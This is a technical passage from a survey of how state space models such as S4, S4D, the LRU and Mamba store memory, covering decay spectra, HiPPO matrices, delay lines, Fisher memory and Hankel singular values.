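Guan and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues before and after training on Pathfinder. The magnitudes began close to 1 and barely changed, whereas the readout weights changed a great deal in every layer. They conclude that training may work mainly by changing parameters other than the eigenvalues.

The plot of magnitudes is weaker evidence than it looks, because large changes in long time constants are hard to see on an axis from 0 to 1. With the step sizes used for this task, a mode's time constant could grow from 200 to 2,000 steps while its magnitude rose only from 0.995 to 0.9995.

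The memory functions are more informative, and they show that training somewhat lengthened the layers' memory. But layers with the three simpler spectra still had shorter memories after training than layers with the HiPPO spectra had before it. This comparison, too, covers only Pathfinder.

Guan and colleagues don't state whether the frozen runs also fixed $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ was still trained, all the time constants in a channel could change together, with only their ratios fixed. The frozen results would then show that a model can do without adjusting each mode separately, but it might still need to adjust its overall memory length.

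### Why a short memory tends to stay short

Guan and colleagues explain the importance of the starting spectrum with an argument about gradients. Take a single layer with fixed eigenvalues, random inputs of variance $\sigma^2$ and a trainable linear readout $\theta$. Suppose that the correct output is a weighted sum of past inputs, $y_t = \sum_k \alpha_k x_{t-k}$. The gradient of the mean squared error is

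$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[h_t(\theta^\top h_t - y_t)\right].$$

Only the second term depends on the task. With all write weights equal to 1, that term is $-2\sigma^2\sum_k \alpha_k v_k$, so the input from $k$ steps ago affects learning only through $v_k$, the same vector that appears in the memory function. If every mode has almost fully decayed by lag 500, $v_{500}$ is close to zero, and the readout receives nearly the same updates whether or not the task depends on that input.

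A faint memory still produces some gradient, which repeated updates can build on. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the longest possible memory, even if this reduces accuracy. They also warn that training the eigenvalues to improve memory at one lag reduces it at others, because total memory across lags is fixed. Training has no explicit mechanism for restoring memory at a lag once it is lost.

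The derivation holds the eigenvalues fixed, so it doesn't rule out that training could lengthen their timescales when the task requires it. *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Li et al., 2020) studies trainable decay rates in a continuous-time linear network with kernel $\sum_n a_n e^{-w_n t}$. In the gradient for $w_n$, the error at lag $t$ is multiplied by $t\,e^{-w_n t}$. For a mode with a time constant of 100 steps, this factor is about 11,000 times smaller at lag 2,000 than at lag 1,000. Errors at lags far beyond a mode's current time constant therefore contribute very little to the gradient for its decay rate.

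Li and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on training time. They considered a target made of a short-range part, which the network already fits, and a bump at a distant lag $D$. The time before the loss changes appreciably grows at least as fast as $e^{cD}/D^2$ for some positive constant $c$. Until then the loss stays on a high plateau, because the network misses the bump and the bump barely affects the gradient. The theorem assumes white-noise inputs and idealised gradient descent, but they saw similar plateaus in a nonlinear recurrent network trained with Adam.

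A small experiment in *Autocorrelation Matters* shows the same dependence on initialization. A diagonal SSM with 32 modes had to output the sum of the first and last inputs in a sequence of 128, so its kernel needed spikes at lags 0 and 127. Models whose eigenvalues were initialized with a real part of zero, and so without decay, learned the spike at lag 127, while models initialized at −1/2 had trouble learning it, even though training could change their real parts.

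Training does move the eigenvalues in some models. Rickenbach and colleagues observed shifts in the spectra of S4 and the LRU, and in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025), two linear-attention models learned such fast decay that they did worse than a model with a fixed identity matrix. In *Autocorrelation Matters*, S4D's accuracy on Path-X rose from 92.0% to 97.6% when 10% of its state vectors started with real parts of zero, and its average over the six Long Range Arena tasks rose from 84.9% to 87.1%. After training, only 1.3% to 4.3% of all real parts were still zero or positive, depending on the task. Most of the zeros had therefore become negative, but some may have moved only slightly, which would leave those modes with extremely long memory.

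Long time constants may thus reflect the designer's choice rather than what the task requires. S4D has modes with time constants of 2,000 steps on Retrieval because the standard range of $\Delta$ produces them, and the frozen runs suggest that very different spectra would work equally well. A spectrum with short time constants is no easier to interpret, since the task may have required distant inputs that never produced a usable gradient. Better evidence would come from training the same model from several initial spectra and checking whether the time constants converge.

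### How to spread N decay rates

If the initial eigenvalues matter this much, the designer needs a good way to choose them. A single exponential covers only one range of lags. With a time constant of 100 steps, it falls by a factor of about 8,000 between lags 100 and 1,000. Correlations in natural text fade much more slowly, approximately as a power law $k^{-\alpha}$ in the lag $k$, which falls by the same factor every time the lag grows tenfold.

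A sum of exponentials can imitate power-law decay. *Recurrent Neural Networks with more flexible memory* (2023) describes one with time constants $c^i$ for $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ and weights proportional to $c^{-\alpha i}$. Multiplying the lag by $c$ gives each exponential the value that the next faster one had before, so the sum is multiplied by about $c^{-\alpha}$, as a power law would be.

For $\alpha = 1/2$ and seven modes with time constants of 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 1,000,000 steps, the sum is 0.799 at lag 1, 0.252 at lag 10, 0.079 at lag 100 and 0.025 at lag 1,000. Each tenfold increase in lag divides it by about 3.2, compared with $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, for the exact power law. Between these lags, slight bumps in the sum make its ratio to the exact curve vary by about 8%.

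Many modes with equal weights can also produce power-law decay if long time constants are rarer than short ones. At lag $k$, modes with time constants far below $k$ have almost completely decayed, so nearly all of the kernel comes from modes with time constants around $k$ or above. *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to show that if the density of time constants falls as $\tau^{-1-\beta}$, the memory fades as $k^{-\beta}$.

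When timescales are spaced geometrically, the number of modes needed grows only with the logarithm of the longest lag. *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015) derives this for a model of synapses and describes the trade-off in choosing the ratio between successive timescales. A larger ratio needs fewer variables but makes the decay curve bumpier. Covering lags up to a million takes about six steps with a ratio of 10 and about twenty with a ratio of 2.

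Li and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic estimate. Their construction needs on the order of $\omega\varepsilon^{-1/\omega}$ modes to match a kernel that falls as $t^{-(1+\omega)}$ to within an error $\varepsilon$, and this number becomes enormous as $\omega$ approaches zero. It is only an upper bound on the number required, and it includes the error over unlimited time. Geometric spacing avoids this growth by covering a finite range of lags.

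### Is geometric spacing optimal?

Cao (2026), in *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences*, proves that it is, for one precisely defined problem. The aim is to approximate $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, at all lags from 1 to $T$ with a sum of $N$ exponentials, and to make the largest error as small as possible. With geometrically spaced rates, this error is at most

$$C\exp\left(-\frac{\pi^2 N}{\ln T + C'}\right),$$

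where $C$ and $C'$ depend only on $\beta$. A Laplace transform turns the task into approximating a power function by ratios of polynomials. Known theory gives the best positions for the poles of such ratios, and they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Any other spacing does worse once $N$ is large enough.

Evenly spaced decay rates are a poor choice for long contexts. Cao derives an error of at least $C\exp(-C'N/\sqrt{T})$ for $N$ evenly spaced modes over $T$ steps. When $T$ goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, $\sqrt{T}$ grows by a factor of 32, so $N$ must grow by the same factor to keep this bound constant. With geometric spacing, about twice as many modes maintain the accuracy, because $\ln T$ only doubles. If 16 modes have decay rates evenly spaced between 0.001 and 1 per step, the slowest has a time constant of 1,000 steps and the next slowest only 15, so no mode covers the lags between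 them. Geometric spacing would make each time constant about 1.6 times the one before.

Cao also measures how far two modes duplicate each other. For decay rates $p$ and $q$, the normalised overlap between their exponentials is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{pq}}{p+q}.$$

The normalized overlap between two exponentially decaying modes depends only on the ratio of their rates. It is 0.999 for a ratio of 1.1, 0.94 for a ratio of 2 and 0.57 for a ratio of 10. Modes with rates of 0.9 and 1.0 are therefore nearly interchangeable, but modes with rates of 0.001 and 0.1 are not, even though the rates in each pair differ by about the same amount.

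When rates are drawn at random, some nearly coincide and others are far apart. Among 100 points drawn uniformly from an interval, the expected smallest gap is about a hundredth of the even spacing, and the largest is several times that spacing. S4D draws $\Delta$ log-uniformly, so its time constants are spread geometrically on average but unevenly in any one model. Cao's bound ranks random spacing below geometric spacing only as $N$ grows with $T$ fixed, so it doesn't show how much the unevenness matters in a network with a few dozen modes and a context of thousands of tokens.

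The theorem also assumes that the right kernel to learn is a power law. Cao justifies this for text by assuming that correlations fall as a power law and that each doubling of the context adds roughly the same amount of predictive information. A layer that has to link pixels exactly 128 steps apart needs a different kernel, and real decay rates alone don't provide the frequencies to build it.

### Geometric spacing in language models

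Cao built the result into a method called Position-Adaptive Spectral Tapering (PoST). The model learns one decay rate and the positive gaps between successive rates on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the rates in order. The gaps start out equal. PoST also slows the decay as the text gets longer. At position $t$, a fixed geometric spectrum designed for length $T$ has only a fraction $\ln t/\ln T$ of its time constants no longer than the text read so far. PoST divides the decay rate of mode $k$ by $t^{\alpha_k}$, where $\alpha_k$ runs from 1 for the slowest mode to 0 for the fastest, so the slowest time constant grows in proportion to the length of the text while the fastest stays the same.

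Cao first tested PoST on multi-query associative recall, training two-layer models on sequences of 512 tokens and testing them on sequences of up to 4,096. Longer test sequences also contained more key-value pairs. At the largest state size, PoST raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 72.7% for Mamba-2, a successor of Mamba, and from 83.8% to 87.8% for RWKV-7, another gated recurrent model. It improved the average in 14 of the 15 combinations of architecture and state size.

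In language models trained on 2,048-token texts, gains on seven general benchmarks averaged at most 0.8 points. The 180-million-parameter Mamba-2 improved much more at retrieving sentences hidden in long texts, with average accuracy rising from 6.3% to 18.8%. The 440-million-parameter Mamba-2's average rose from 24.4% to 28.0%, but its accuracy on the easiest variant at 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, fell from 30.4% to 16.2%. RWKV-7 did not improve at retrieval. Every comparison introduced the geometric spacing and the position scaling together, so the results don't show which of them helped.

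Cao also examined the trained models and found that most heads of the standard Mamba-2 clustered at similar fast timescales. He computed these timescales from the decay parameter alone, but the actual decay also depends on $\Delta$, which has a separate learned offset in each head, so heads with the same decay parameter can still decay at different speeds. The clustering may not come from training, because Mamba-2 starts from roughly evenly spaced rates, which crowd together at the fast end of a logarithmic scale.

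The PoST models, in contrast, started with geometric spacing and remained close to it after training. Cao takes this as evidence that geometric spacing suits natural language. But the method forces the rates to stay in order, and Guan and colleagues' results suggest that a spectrum would remain near its starting point even if other spectra suited the task equally well.

### Matching the timescale to the data

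Geometric spacing fixes the ratios between time constants but not their overall scale, which in S4D depends on $\Delta$. The usual rule sets $\Delta$ proportional to $1/L$ for sequences of length $L$. *Autocorrelation Matters* replaces it with a rule that accounts for how strongly the inputs are correlated.

The criterion is that the output should not grow with sequence length at the start of training. For a layer with $m$ modes, none of which grows over time, the paper proves that

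$$\mathbb{E}[y_L^2] \le \Delta^2 m^2 L\,\lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the input's autocorrelation matrix, whose entries are the average products of inputs at two positions. (It has nothing to do with the eigenvalues of the transition matrix.) Keeping the bound constant requires $\Delta$ to scale as $1/\sqrt{L\lambda_{\max}}$.

For uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1 and $\Delta$ should scale as $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a constant sequence, $\lambda_{\max}$ is $L$, so the scaling returns to $1/L$. The scalings differ because a mode without decay sums its inputs. Uncorrelated inputs partly cancel, so their sum grows as $\sqrt{L}$, while identical inputs add up to $L$ times one input. At a length of 1,024, S4D has a time constant of 64 steps with $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{L}$ and 2,048 steps with $\Delta = 1/L$.

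On MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, resized to various lengths and read pixel by pixel, $\lambda_{\max}$ grew almost linearly with $L$. The usual $1/L$ rule therefore suits images, whose neighbouring pixels are similar. But the stability limit matters mainly for modes without decay. With the standard real part of −1/2, the output stayed stable at every scaling tested, from $L^{-1}$ to $L^{-0.25}$, because older inputs fade before they accumulate.

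The choice of scale still affected learning. On a copying task with uncorrelated inputs, the common range of $\Delta$, from $1/L$ to 0.1, consistently did worse than ranges that began at $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a given negative real part, a smaller $\Delta$ makes memory fade more slowly, so the models with the longest initial memory were less accurate. Guan and colleagues make an exception to their advice only for tasks that need extremely short memory, and copying a whole sequence is not such a task.

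## Equal memories from different eigenvalues: HiPPO matrices and delay lines

The LRU and S4D have diagonal transition matrices, so their modes never interact inside the state. S4 began with a non-diagonal matrix. Two layers with non-diagonal matrices can have the same eigenvalues but very different memory, or quite different eigenvalues but almost identical responses to most inputs. The simplest case is a delay line.

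### A hundred inputs and no time constant

A delay line writes each input into its first unit and moves everything else along by one place. With three units,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_t = \begin{pmatrix}x_t\\x_{t-1}\\x_{t-2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

A delay line's transition matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are all zero. The formula for the time constant therefore gives zero steps, yet a delay line of $N$ units holds the last $N$ inputs exactly. A layer whose transition matrix is all zeros has the same eigenvalues but holds only the current input.

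These eigenvalues are also very sensitive to small changes in the weights. Suppose the last unit feeds back into the first with a small weight $\varepsilon$. One trip round the loop takes $N$ steps and multiplies the state by $\varepsilon$, so every eigenvalue satisfies $\lambda^N = \varepsilon$. For $N = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, all the eigenvalues move from 0 to a circle of radius 0.79, although the feedback returns only a ten-billionth of each input.

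The eigenvalues are now distinct, so the spectrum determines the memory function, as it did for S4D. The memory function is almost exactly 1 at every lag up to 99, so the hundred modes together retain a hundred inputs, even though each mode has a time constant of only 4.3 steps. The time constants alone therefore don't show how much an ideal readout could recover, although the full set of eigenvalues determines it.

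### Growth before decay

A delay line is one example of a Jordan block, a matrix that repeats a single eigenvalue along the diagonal and has ones next to it. With two units and an eigenvalue of 0.9,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.9&1\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^k = \begin{pmatrix}0.9^k & k\,0.9^{k-1}\\0&0.9^k\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the input enters the second unit and the output comes from the first, the kernel is $k\,0.9^{k-1}$. The second unit keeps feeding the first while both decay, so the response grows at first, peaking at 3.87 at lags 9 and 10. It doesn't drop below its lag-1 value until lag 35. At lag 50 it is about 56 times $0.9^{50}$.

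A diagonal layer can do nearly the same. Take two modes with eigenvalues 0.91 and 0.89 and give them readout weights of 50 and −50:

$$50\,(0.91^k - 0.89^k).$$

At lag 0 the two contributions cancel. The second then decays slightly faster than the first, and the difference between them emerges.

| Lag | Single mode, 0.9 | Jordan block, 0.9 | Diagonal pair, 0.91 and 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
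| 10 | 0.35 | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Unlike the Jordan block, the diagonal matrix is normal. Its state shrinks at every step, and only the output grows. The cancellation now occurs in the readout weights instead of the transition matrix, so diagonal models such as S4D can have the problem too. Moving the eigenvalues closer together makes the imitation more accurate but requires larger weights. Reducing the gap from 0.02 to 0.0002 takes weights of ±5,000.

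In *The Illusion of State*, Dadwal generalises the Jordan example. If the dominant Jordan block has size $m$ and the spectral radius is $\rho$, memory after $k$ steps is proportional to $k^{m-1}\rho^k$, which peaks at $m-1$ time constants, or about 85 steps for $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$. In his experiments, transition matrices with such blocks substantially improved associative recall but made models worse at counting tasks on formal languages. LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations, suppressed the growth without removing the longer memory.

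The polynomial factor applies in full only if eigenvalues coincide exactly and the matrix lacks a complete set of eigenvectors. A diagonal matrix always has a complete set, so for S4D $m$ is 1 and the law reduces to an ordinary exponential. That exponential is correct at very long lags but doesn't account for anything in the last column of the table.

### The HiPPO matrix and its normal part

S4's standard starting matrix, HiPPO-LegS, is the most important practical case. Its state stores the past as coefficients of Legendre polynomials, with recent inputs weighted more heavily. Numbering rows and columns from 0, its entries are

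$$A_{nk} = \begin{cases}-\sqrt{(2n+1)(2k+1)} & n > k\\ -(n+1) & n = k\\ 0 & n < k.\end{cases}$$

This matrix is triangular too, so its eigenvalues are −1, −2, and so on to −$N$. In S4D-LegS, Gu and colleagues replace it with what remains after adding $pp^\top$, where $p_n = \sqrt{n+1/2}$. For $N = 2$ this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\-\sqrt3&-2\end{pmatrix} + pp^\top = \begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\[2pt]-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

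and the eigenvalues change from −1 and −2 to $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$. For any $N$, the result is −1/2 times the identity plus an antisymmetric matrix. Antisymmetric matrices have purely imaginary eigenvalues, so every real part is exactly −1/2. The result is also a normal matrix, and a computer can diagonalise it accurately.

Gu and colleagues prove that the HiPPO-LegS system and its normal version behave alike as $N$ grows, provided that the normal version receives half the input. Their time constants nevertheless differ. With 64 modes, $\Delta = 0.01$ and zero-order hold, HiPPO-LegS has time constants from 1.6 to 100 steps, while all 64 time constants of the normal part are 200 steps.

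The proof uses the fact that a HiPPO state reconstructs its own input. With infinitely many coefficients, the current input is $x = B^\top h$, where $B_n = \sqrt{2n+1}$. Substituting this for half of the input term gives

$$h' = Ah + Bx = Ah + \tfrac12 BB^\top h + \tfrac12 Bx = (A + pp^\top)h + \tfrac12 Bx,$$

because $\tfrac12BB^\top = pp^\top$. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, extend the result to S5, a layer in which many input channels share one state, and find the same factor of 1/2. The factor only rescales the kernel, so a trained readout could absorb it.

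Modes that each decay as $e^{-t/2}$ can add up to a kernel that decays faster. The first coordinate of HiPPO-LegS, for instance, has the kernel $e^{-t}$. The modes of the normal part oscillate at widely different frequencies, so their contributions drift out of phase and cancel.

The result depends on the structure of this particular matrix. When Gu and colleagues added a random rank-one matrix to HiPPO-LegS instead, the kernels changed completely. Removing the low-rank part of S4-FouT, a related matrix based on Fourier series, left modes that oscillated forever, and the resulting model performed poorly.

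### Where the equivalence breaks down

The normal version still has the slow decay. Its antisymmetric part only rotates the state, so after a unit impulse the length of the state is exactly $\tfrac{N}{2}e^{-t/2}$. At any fixed later time, the length of the HiPPO-LegS state grows only as $\sqrt N$. The extra length in the normal version comes from rapid oscillations, which largely average out when the input is smooth.

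Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues (2023) worked out how far the equivalence extends in *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization*. For a fixed, sufficiently smooth input, the difference between the two outputs shrinks as $1/N$. For a unit impulse the outputs do not converge, and for every $N$ there is an input for which the difference does not vanish. The highest problematic frequency grows as $N^2$, so a larger state raises this frequency but does not eliminate it.

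Yu and colleagues trained S4D and S4 to estimate the amplitude of sine waves with frequencies from 0 to 80, then tested them on frequencies up to 100. S4D's response has a spike near 83. For frequencies above 80, its estimates fell from 0 to below −4 as the true amplitude rose from 0 to 1, whereas S4 extrapolated much better. S4D also lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the researchers added 10% sinusoidal noise at the frequencies it is sensitive to. They chose this noise to make S4D fail, and ordinary images rarely contain anything like it.

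Using only the normal part of HiPPO-LegS may reduce accuracy more on raw audio. Gu and colleagues classified spoken words from sequences of 16,000 samples, with the transition and write weights frozen at their starting values. S4 with HiPPO-LegS reached 85.3%, and S4D with the normal part reached 77.2%. Training those weights narrowed the gap from 8 points to 2. On sCIFAR, the frozen models were 1.4 points apart. The larger gap on audio is consistent with a theorem that covers smooth inputs and large states, although the experiment didn't test smoothness separately.

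S4 and S4D have different eigenvalues at initialisation, although Guan and colleagues treat them as equivalent on the ground that their eigenvalues are the same. The resemblance comes from the theorem above. Gu and colleagues also tested S4D-Real, a diagonal model that does have the eigenvalues of S4's HiPPO-LegS matrix, −1 to −$N$. It scored 5 points below S4D-Inv on sCIFAR and 10 points below it on spoken words.

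In exact arithmetic S4D-Real could match S4, because layers with the same distinct eigenvalues have the same memory function. The difficulty lies in the weights it would need. The third HiPPO-LegS kernel is

$$\sqrt5\,(e^{-t} - 6e^{-2t} + 6e^{-3t}),$$

a mixture of three modes whose weights come from a Legendre polynomial. These weights alternate in sign and grow exponentially with the degree. In the eleventh kernel, the largest number in the bracket is about 2.3 million, while the bracket as a whole never exceeds 1. In the sixty-fourth it is above $10^{45}$, and ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits. Training from random readout weights is very unlikely to find such a combination, and a computer couldn't evaluate it if it did.

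Yu and colleagues address this by adding a small perturbation to the HiPPO matrix and diagonalising the result. The perturbed matrix's eigenvalues don't approximate −1 to −$N$ at all, but the layer's response to every frequency stays close to the original. With normalised write and readout weights and a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$, the error is about $(2\ln N + 4)\,\varepsilon$. Three very different spectra can therefore describe nearly the same layer. Their model averaged 86.6% on Long Range Arena, against 86.1% for S4 and 84.9% for S4D, and matched S4 on Path-X.

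A non-normal matrix can make some states grow before they decay, but in continuous time this happens only if the symmetric part of the matrix, $(A + A^\top)/2$, has a positive eigenvalue, as Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018) explain in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*. For HiPPO-LegS, the symmetric part is $-\tfrac12 I - pp^\top$, whose eigenvalues are all at most −1/2. So the state always shrinks, but in some directions it initially shrinks at a rate of only 1/2, which is half the slowest rate in the spectrum and equal to the rate of the normal part.

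### Why the eigenvectors return under noise

One could object that eigenvectors are only a choice of coordinates. Without noise, a trained linear readout can undo that choice, as with the memory function.

The looped delay line shows how the inversion can amplify rounding errors. In its original coordinates, a readout recovers the input from 99 steps ago with a weight of 1. In the diagonal coordinates, each mode has shrunk that input to about a ten-billionth of its original size, so the readout needs a weight of about 80 million on every mode. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are around one part in ten million, and multiplying them by these weights makes them larger than the input.

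Ballarin and colleagues note that simulations recover the full memory of delay lines and cyclic networks but often underestimate the memory of other networks. In a delay line, the traces of successive inputs, $B$, $AB$ and so on, point along separate axes, while in many random networks they become nearly parallel. Ballarin and colleagues therefore criticise earlier recommendations, such as making networks sparse to increase their memory, though such choices could still matter at limited precision.

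Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, made noise part of the definition. In their linear network, every unit receives independent noise of variance 1 at each step:

$$h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t + z_t, \qquad \|B\| = 1.$$

The Fisher memory $J(k)$ measures how much information the state holds about the input from $k$ steps ago:

$$J(k) = (A^kB)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(A^kB), \qquad \Sigma = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}A^j(A^j)^\top.$$

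This expression measures what remains of the input relative to the accumulated noise, whose covariance is $\Sigma$. The memory function has the same form, with the covariance of the inputs in place of $\Sigma$. *Short Term Memory Quantifications in Input-Driven Linear Dynamical Systems* (Tiňo and Rodan, 2012) derives a close relation between the two.

For a normal matrix, switching to the eigenvectors is a pure rotation and leaves the noise independent. In each mode, the noise builds up to a variance of $1/(1-|\lambda_n|^2)$, so

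$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}J(k) = \sum_n |b_n|^2(1-|\lambda_n|^2)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}|\lambda_n|^{2k} = \sum_n|b_n|^2 = 1.$$

For normal matrices, the total is 1 for any number of units and any stable set of eigenvalues. Slower modes spread the same information over more lags. Ganguli and colleagues show that the total can reach $N$ for non-normal matrices.

A delay line with a gain $\alpha$ between successive units illustrates the difference. The input from $k$ steps ago has strength $\alpha^k$, and the noise in the same unit has variance $1 + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^{2k}$. Dividing the squared strength by this variance gives $J(k)$. All the eigenvalues are zero for any gain.

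| Gain of a 100-unit delay line | Strength of an input at the last unit | Total Fisher memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 1.1 | 12,500 | 19.4 |

In *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, Ganguli and colleagues describe how the total generally changes as the line gets longer. It stays bounded for gains below 1, grows as $\log N$ at a gain of 1, and grows in proportion to $N$ above 1. Amplification helps because it lifts the signal above noise that enters further along the line, but it requires units that can represent very large values. Ganguli and colleagues find that the total can't exceed about $\sqrt N$ if the units saturate.

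The ranking can reverse when noise is negligible. If only a fraction $f$ of the inputs is non-zero, a nonlinear decoder can recover more than $N$ past inputs, and Ganguli's capacity estimate grows as $N/(f\ln(1/f))$. Orthogonal matrices, which are normal, suit this kind of memory well. No single matrix is therefore best, and memory length depends on the noise and the decoder as well as the layer.

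### What training finds

The theory may be relevant to trained networks even though they have no deliberate noise at test time. Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sequential Non-Normal Dynamics*, argue that random training updates and dropout act as noise, and that a nonlinearity has a similar effect. In linear networks of 100 units without noise, a readout perfectly recovered an input from 99 steps earlier, whether the matrix was orthogonal or a chain like the delay line. The chain did better than the orthogonal matrix when they added either noise or a nonlinearity alone.

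They then trained nonlinear networks from each starting matrix. One task required the network to copy ten symbols at the end of a sequence of 500. Of the 462 runs that started from a chain, 46 got the error below half that of a random baseline. No run that started from an identity or orthogonal matrix did, even though these matrices preserve the state's length. The chain's benefit was small in language modelling and absent in LSTMs, which have gates. The 10% success rate across a hyperparameter search also suggests that the chain was hard to train.

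Orhan and Pitkow found that training itself made orthogonal matrices non-normal. They measured this with the Henrici index,

$$\sqrt{\|A\|_F^2 - \sum_n|\lambda_n|^2},$$

where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The index is zero for a normal matrix. It averaged between 1.0 and 2.7 after successful training, and the average connections had developed a partly chain-like pattern. Kerg and colleagues (2019), who let a network learn non-normal connections without fixing their form, also found chain-like structure on some tasks. The index is a useful check on a dense matrix but useless for S4D or the LRU, because a diagonal matrix scores zero however strongly its readout weights cancel.

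Networks trained on the same task can also end up with different spectra, as Jarne found in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*. Jarne's networks are nonlinear, so their eigenvalues describe the dynamics only approximately, but the result agrees with the frozen S4D runs on Retrieval, where very different spectra worked about equally well.

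*Information dynamics and Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion* (2026) concludes that reliable memory in structured or non-normal networks requires both a spectral radius near 1 and inputs and outputs that align with directions in which the state is stable. The alignment condition agrees with the examples here, but a spectral radius near 1 can't be necessary for every network, since a delay line remembers $N$ steps with a spectral radius of 0.

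### Reading the kernel itself

For a fixed recurrence, a more direct option is to compute the kernel $CA^kB$, which already includes the eigenvectors, the write weights and the readout weights. A simple summary is the lag by which the kernel has accumulated 90% of its total squared weight. This lag is 10 for the single mode at 0.9 and 25 for the Jordan block with the same eigenvalue.

Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models*, examined kernels learned on real data. They trained single-layer models to detect security vulnerabilities in functions from Chromium and the Linux Debian kernel, cut to 256 tokens, and used the frequency with the most power in each kernel as a guide to its range. In a model with only an S4D layer, this frequency corresponded to a period of five or six tokens. In another model, a State Memory Replay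 block before the S4D layer multiplied the token embeddings by the output of a convolution. The period rose to about 50 tokens, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 87.0 to 88.0.

They conclude that S4D alone learned only short-range dependencies. The evidence is weak because the difference in F1 is one point, they report no variation between runs, and a plain convolution scored 87.7. About 90% of the functions are safe, so labelling all of them safe would be more accurate than any of the six models.

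Using frequency is a bigger problem, because a mode's period does not determine how long its memory lasts. A mode with $|\lambda| = 0.99$ and a period of five tokens still has a time constant of 100 tokens. The delay line is the extreme case. Its kernel can be a single spike at lag 1 or at lag 100, and both have the same power at every frequency because the power spectrum discards the phase, which encodes the lag.

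Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, criticise the dominant frequency for a different reason. A kernel can have a sharp peak in one band and most of its energy elsewhere, so they instead use the average frequency and the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency energy. Their model, CodeSSM, has 12 layers, each with one S4D kernel running forwards through the code and another running backwards. When they fine-tuned it to infer variable types, some forward kernels in early layers shifted towards higher frequencies. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of long-range context.

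Their measures also ignore phase, and their own tests of the hidden states don't fully fit the interpretation. After fine-tuning, the model lost syntactic information particularly between nearby tokens, although a shift to short range should have helped there. They suggest that two kernels per layer gave the model too little capacity. The analysis led to architecture changes that improved code search by up to 6 points and type inference by 2. These gains show that the frequencies are informative about the model, but not that high frequency means short memory.

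### Weighing modes by input and readout

A kernel shows the response at each lag but doesn't reveal which parts of the state produce it. Control theory addresses this with two matrices called Gramians:

$$W_c = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}A^kBB^\top(A^k)^\top, \qquad W_o = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(A^k)^\top C^\top C A^k.$$

The controllability Gramian $W_c$ describes how strongly past inputs drive each direction of the state, and the observability Gramian $W_o$ describes how strongly each direction affects present and future outputs. The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $W_cW_o$. A change of coordinates alters both Gramians but not these values, so they remain well defined even when the eigenvectors are badly conditioned. Dadwal also uses Gramians to characterise memory in linear SSMs.

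For one mode with write weight $b$ and readout weight $c$, the Hankel singular value is

$$\frac{|cb|}{1-|\lambda|^2}.$$

It is zero for a mode that the layer doesn't use, whatever its eigenvalue. For the earlier pair of a fast mode ($\lambda = 0.5$, weight 10) and a slow one ($\lambda = 0.99$, weight 0.1), the two Hankel singular values are 13.8 and 4.6. The slow component therefore matters, but less than the fast one.

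In a delay line that reads its last unit, both Gramians are the identity and all $N$ Hankel singular values equal 1. Pruning small eigenvalues would remove the whole layer, but the Hankel values correctly show that every unit is needed.

Scoring modes one at a time is risky even with the right weights. For the diagonal pair at 0.91 and 0.89, the single-mode formula gives Hankel singular values of 291 and 241, but calculating them jointly gives only 63 and 12 because the modes' contributions largely cancel. Removing either mode would leave the other's weight of 50 or −50 uncancelled, so the kernel would start at that value instead of 0.

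A standard method called balanced truncation avoids this by removing combinations of modes. It keeps the $r$ directions with the largest Hankel singular values $\sigma_i$, and at any frequency the response changes by at most

$$2\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i.$$

Because of this bound, the Hankel values are a sound guide to how many state dimensions a fixed linear layer uses. Memory length still has to be computed from the kernel, because a fast-decaying mode with large weights can rank above a slow-decaying one. The bound also covers only one layer, and the nonlinear maps above it can enlarge a small error.

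## Mamba-130M: decay rates that depend on each word

In Mamba, every token changes the decay rates for its own step, so the model has no single kernel as a fixed recurrence does. Gu and Dao (2023) motivate this design in *Mamba* with the Selective Copying task, in which the symbols to remember lie at random distances among filler. A fixed kernel weights inputs only by their lag, so it can't keep one token and skip the next.

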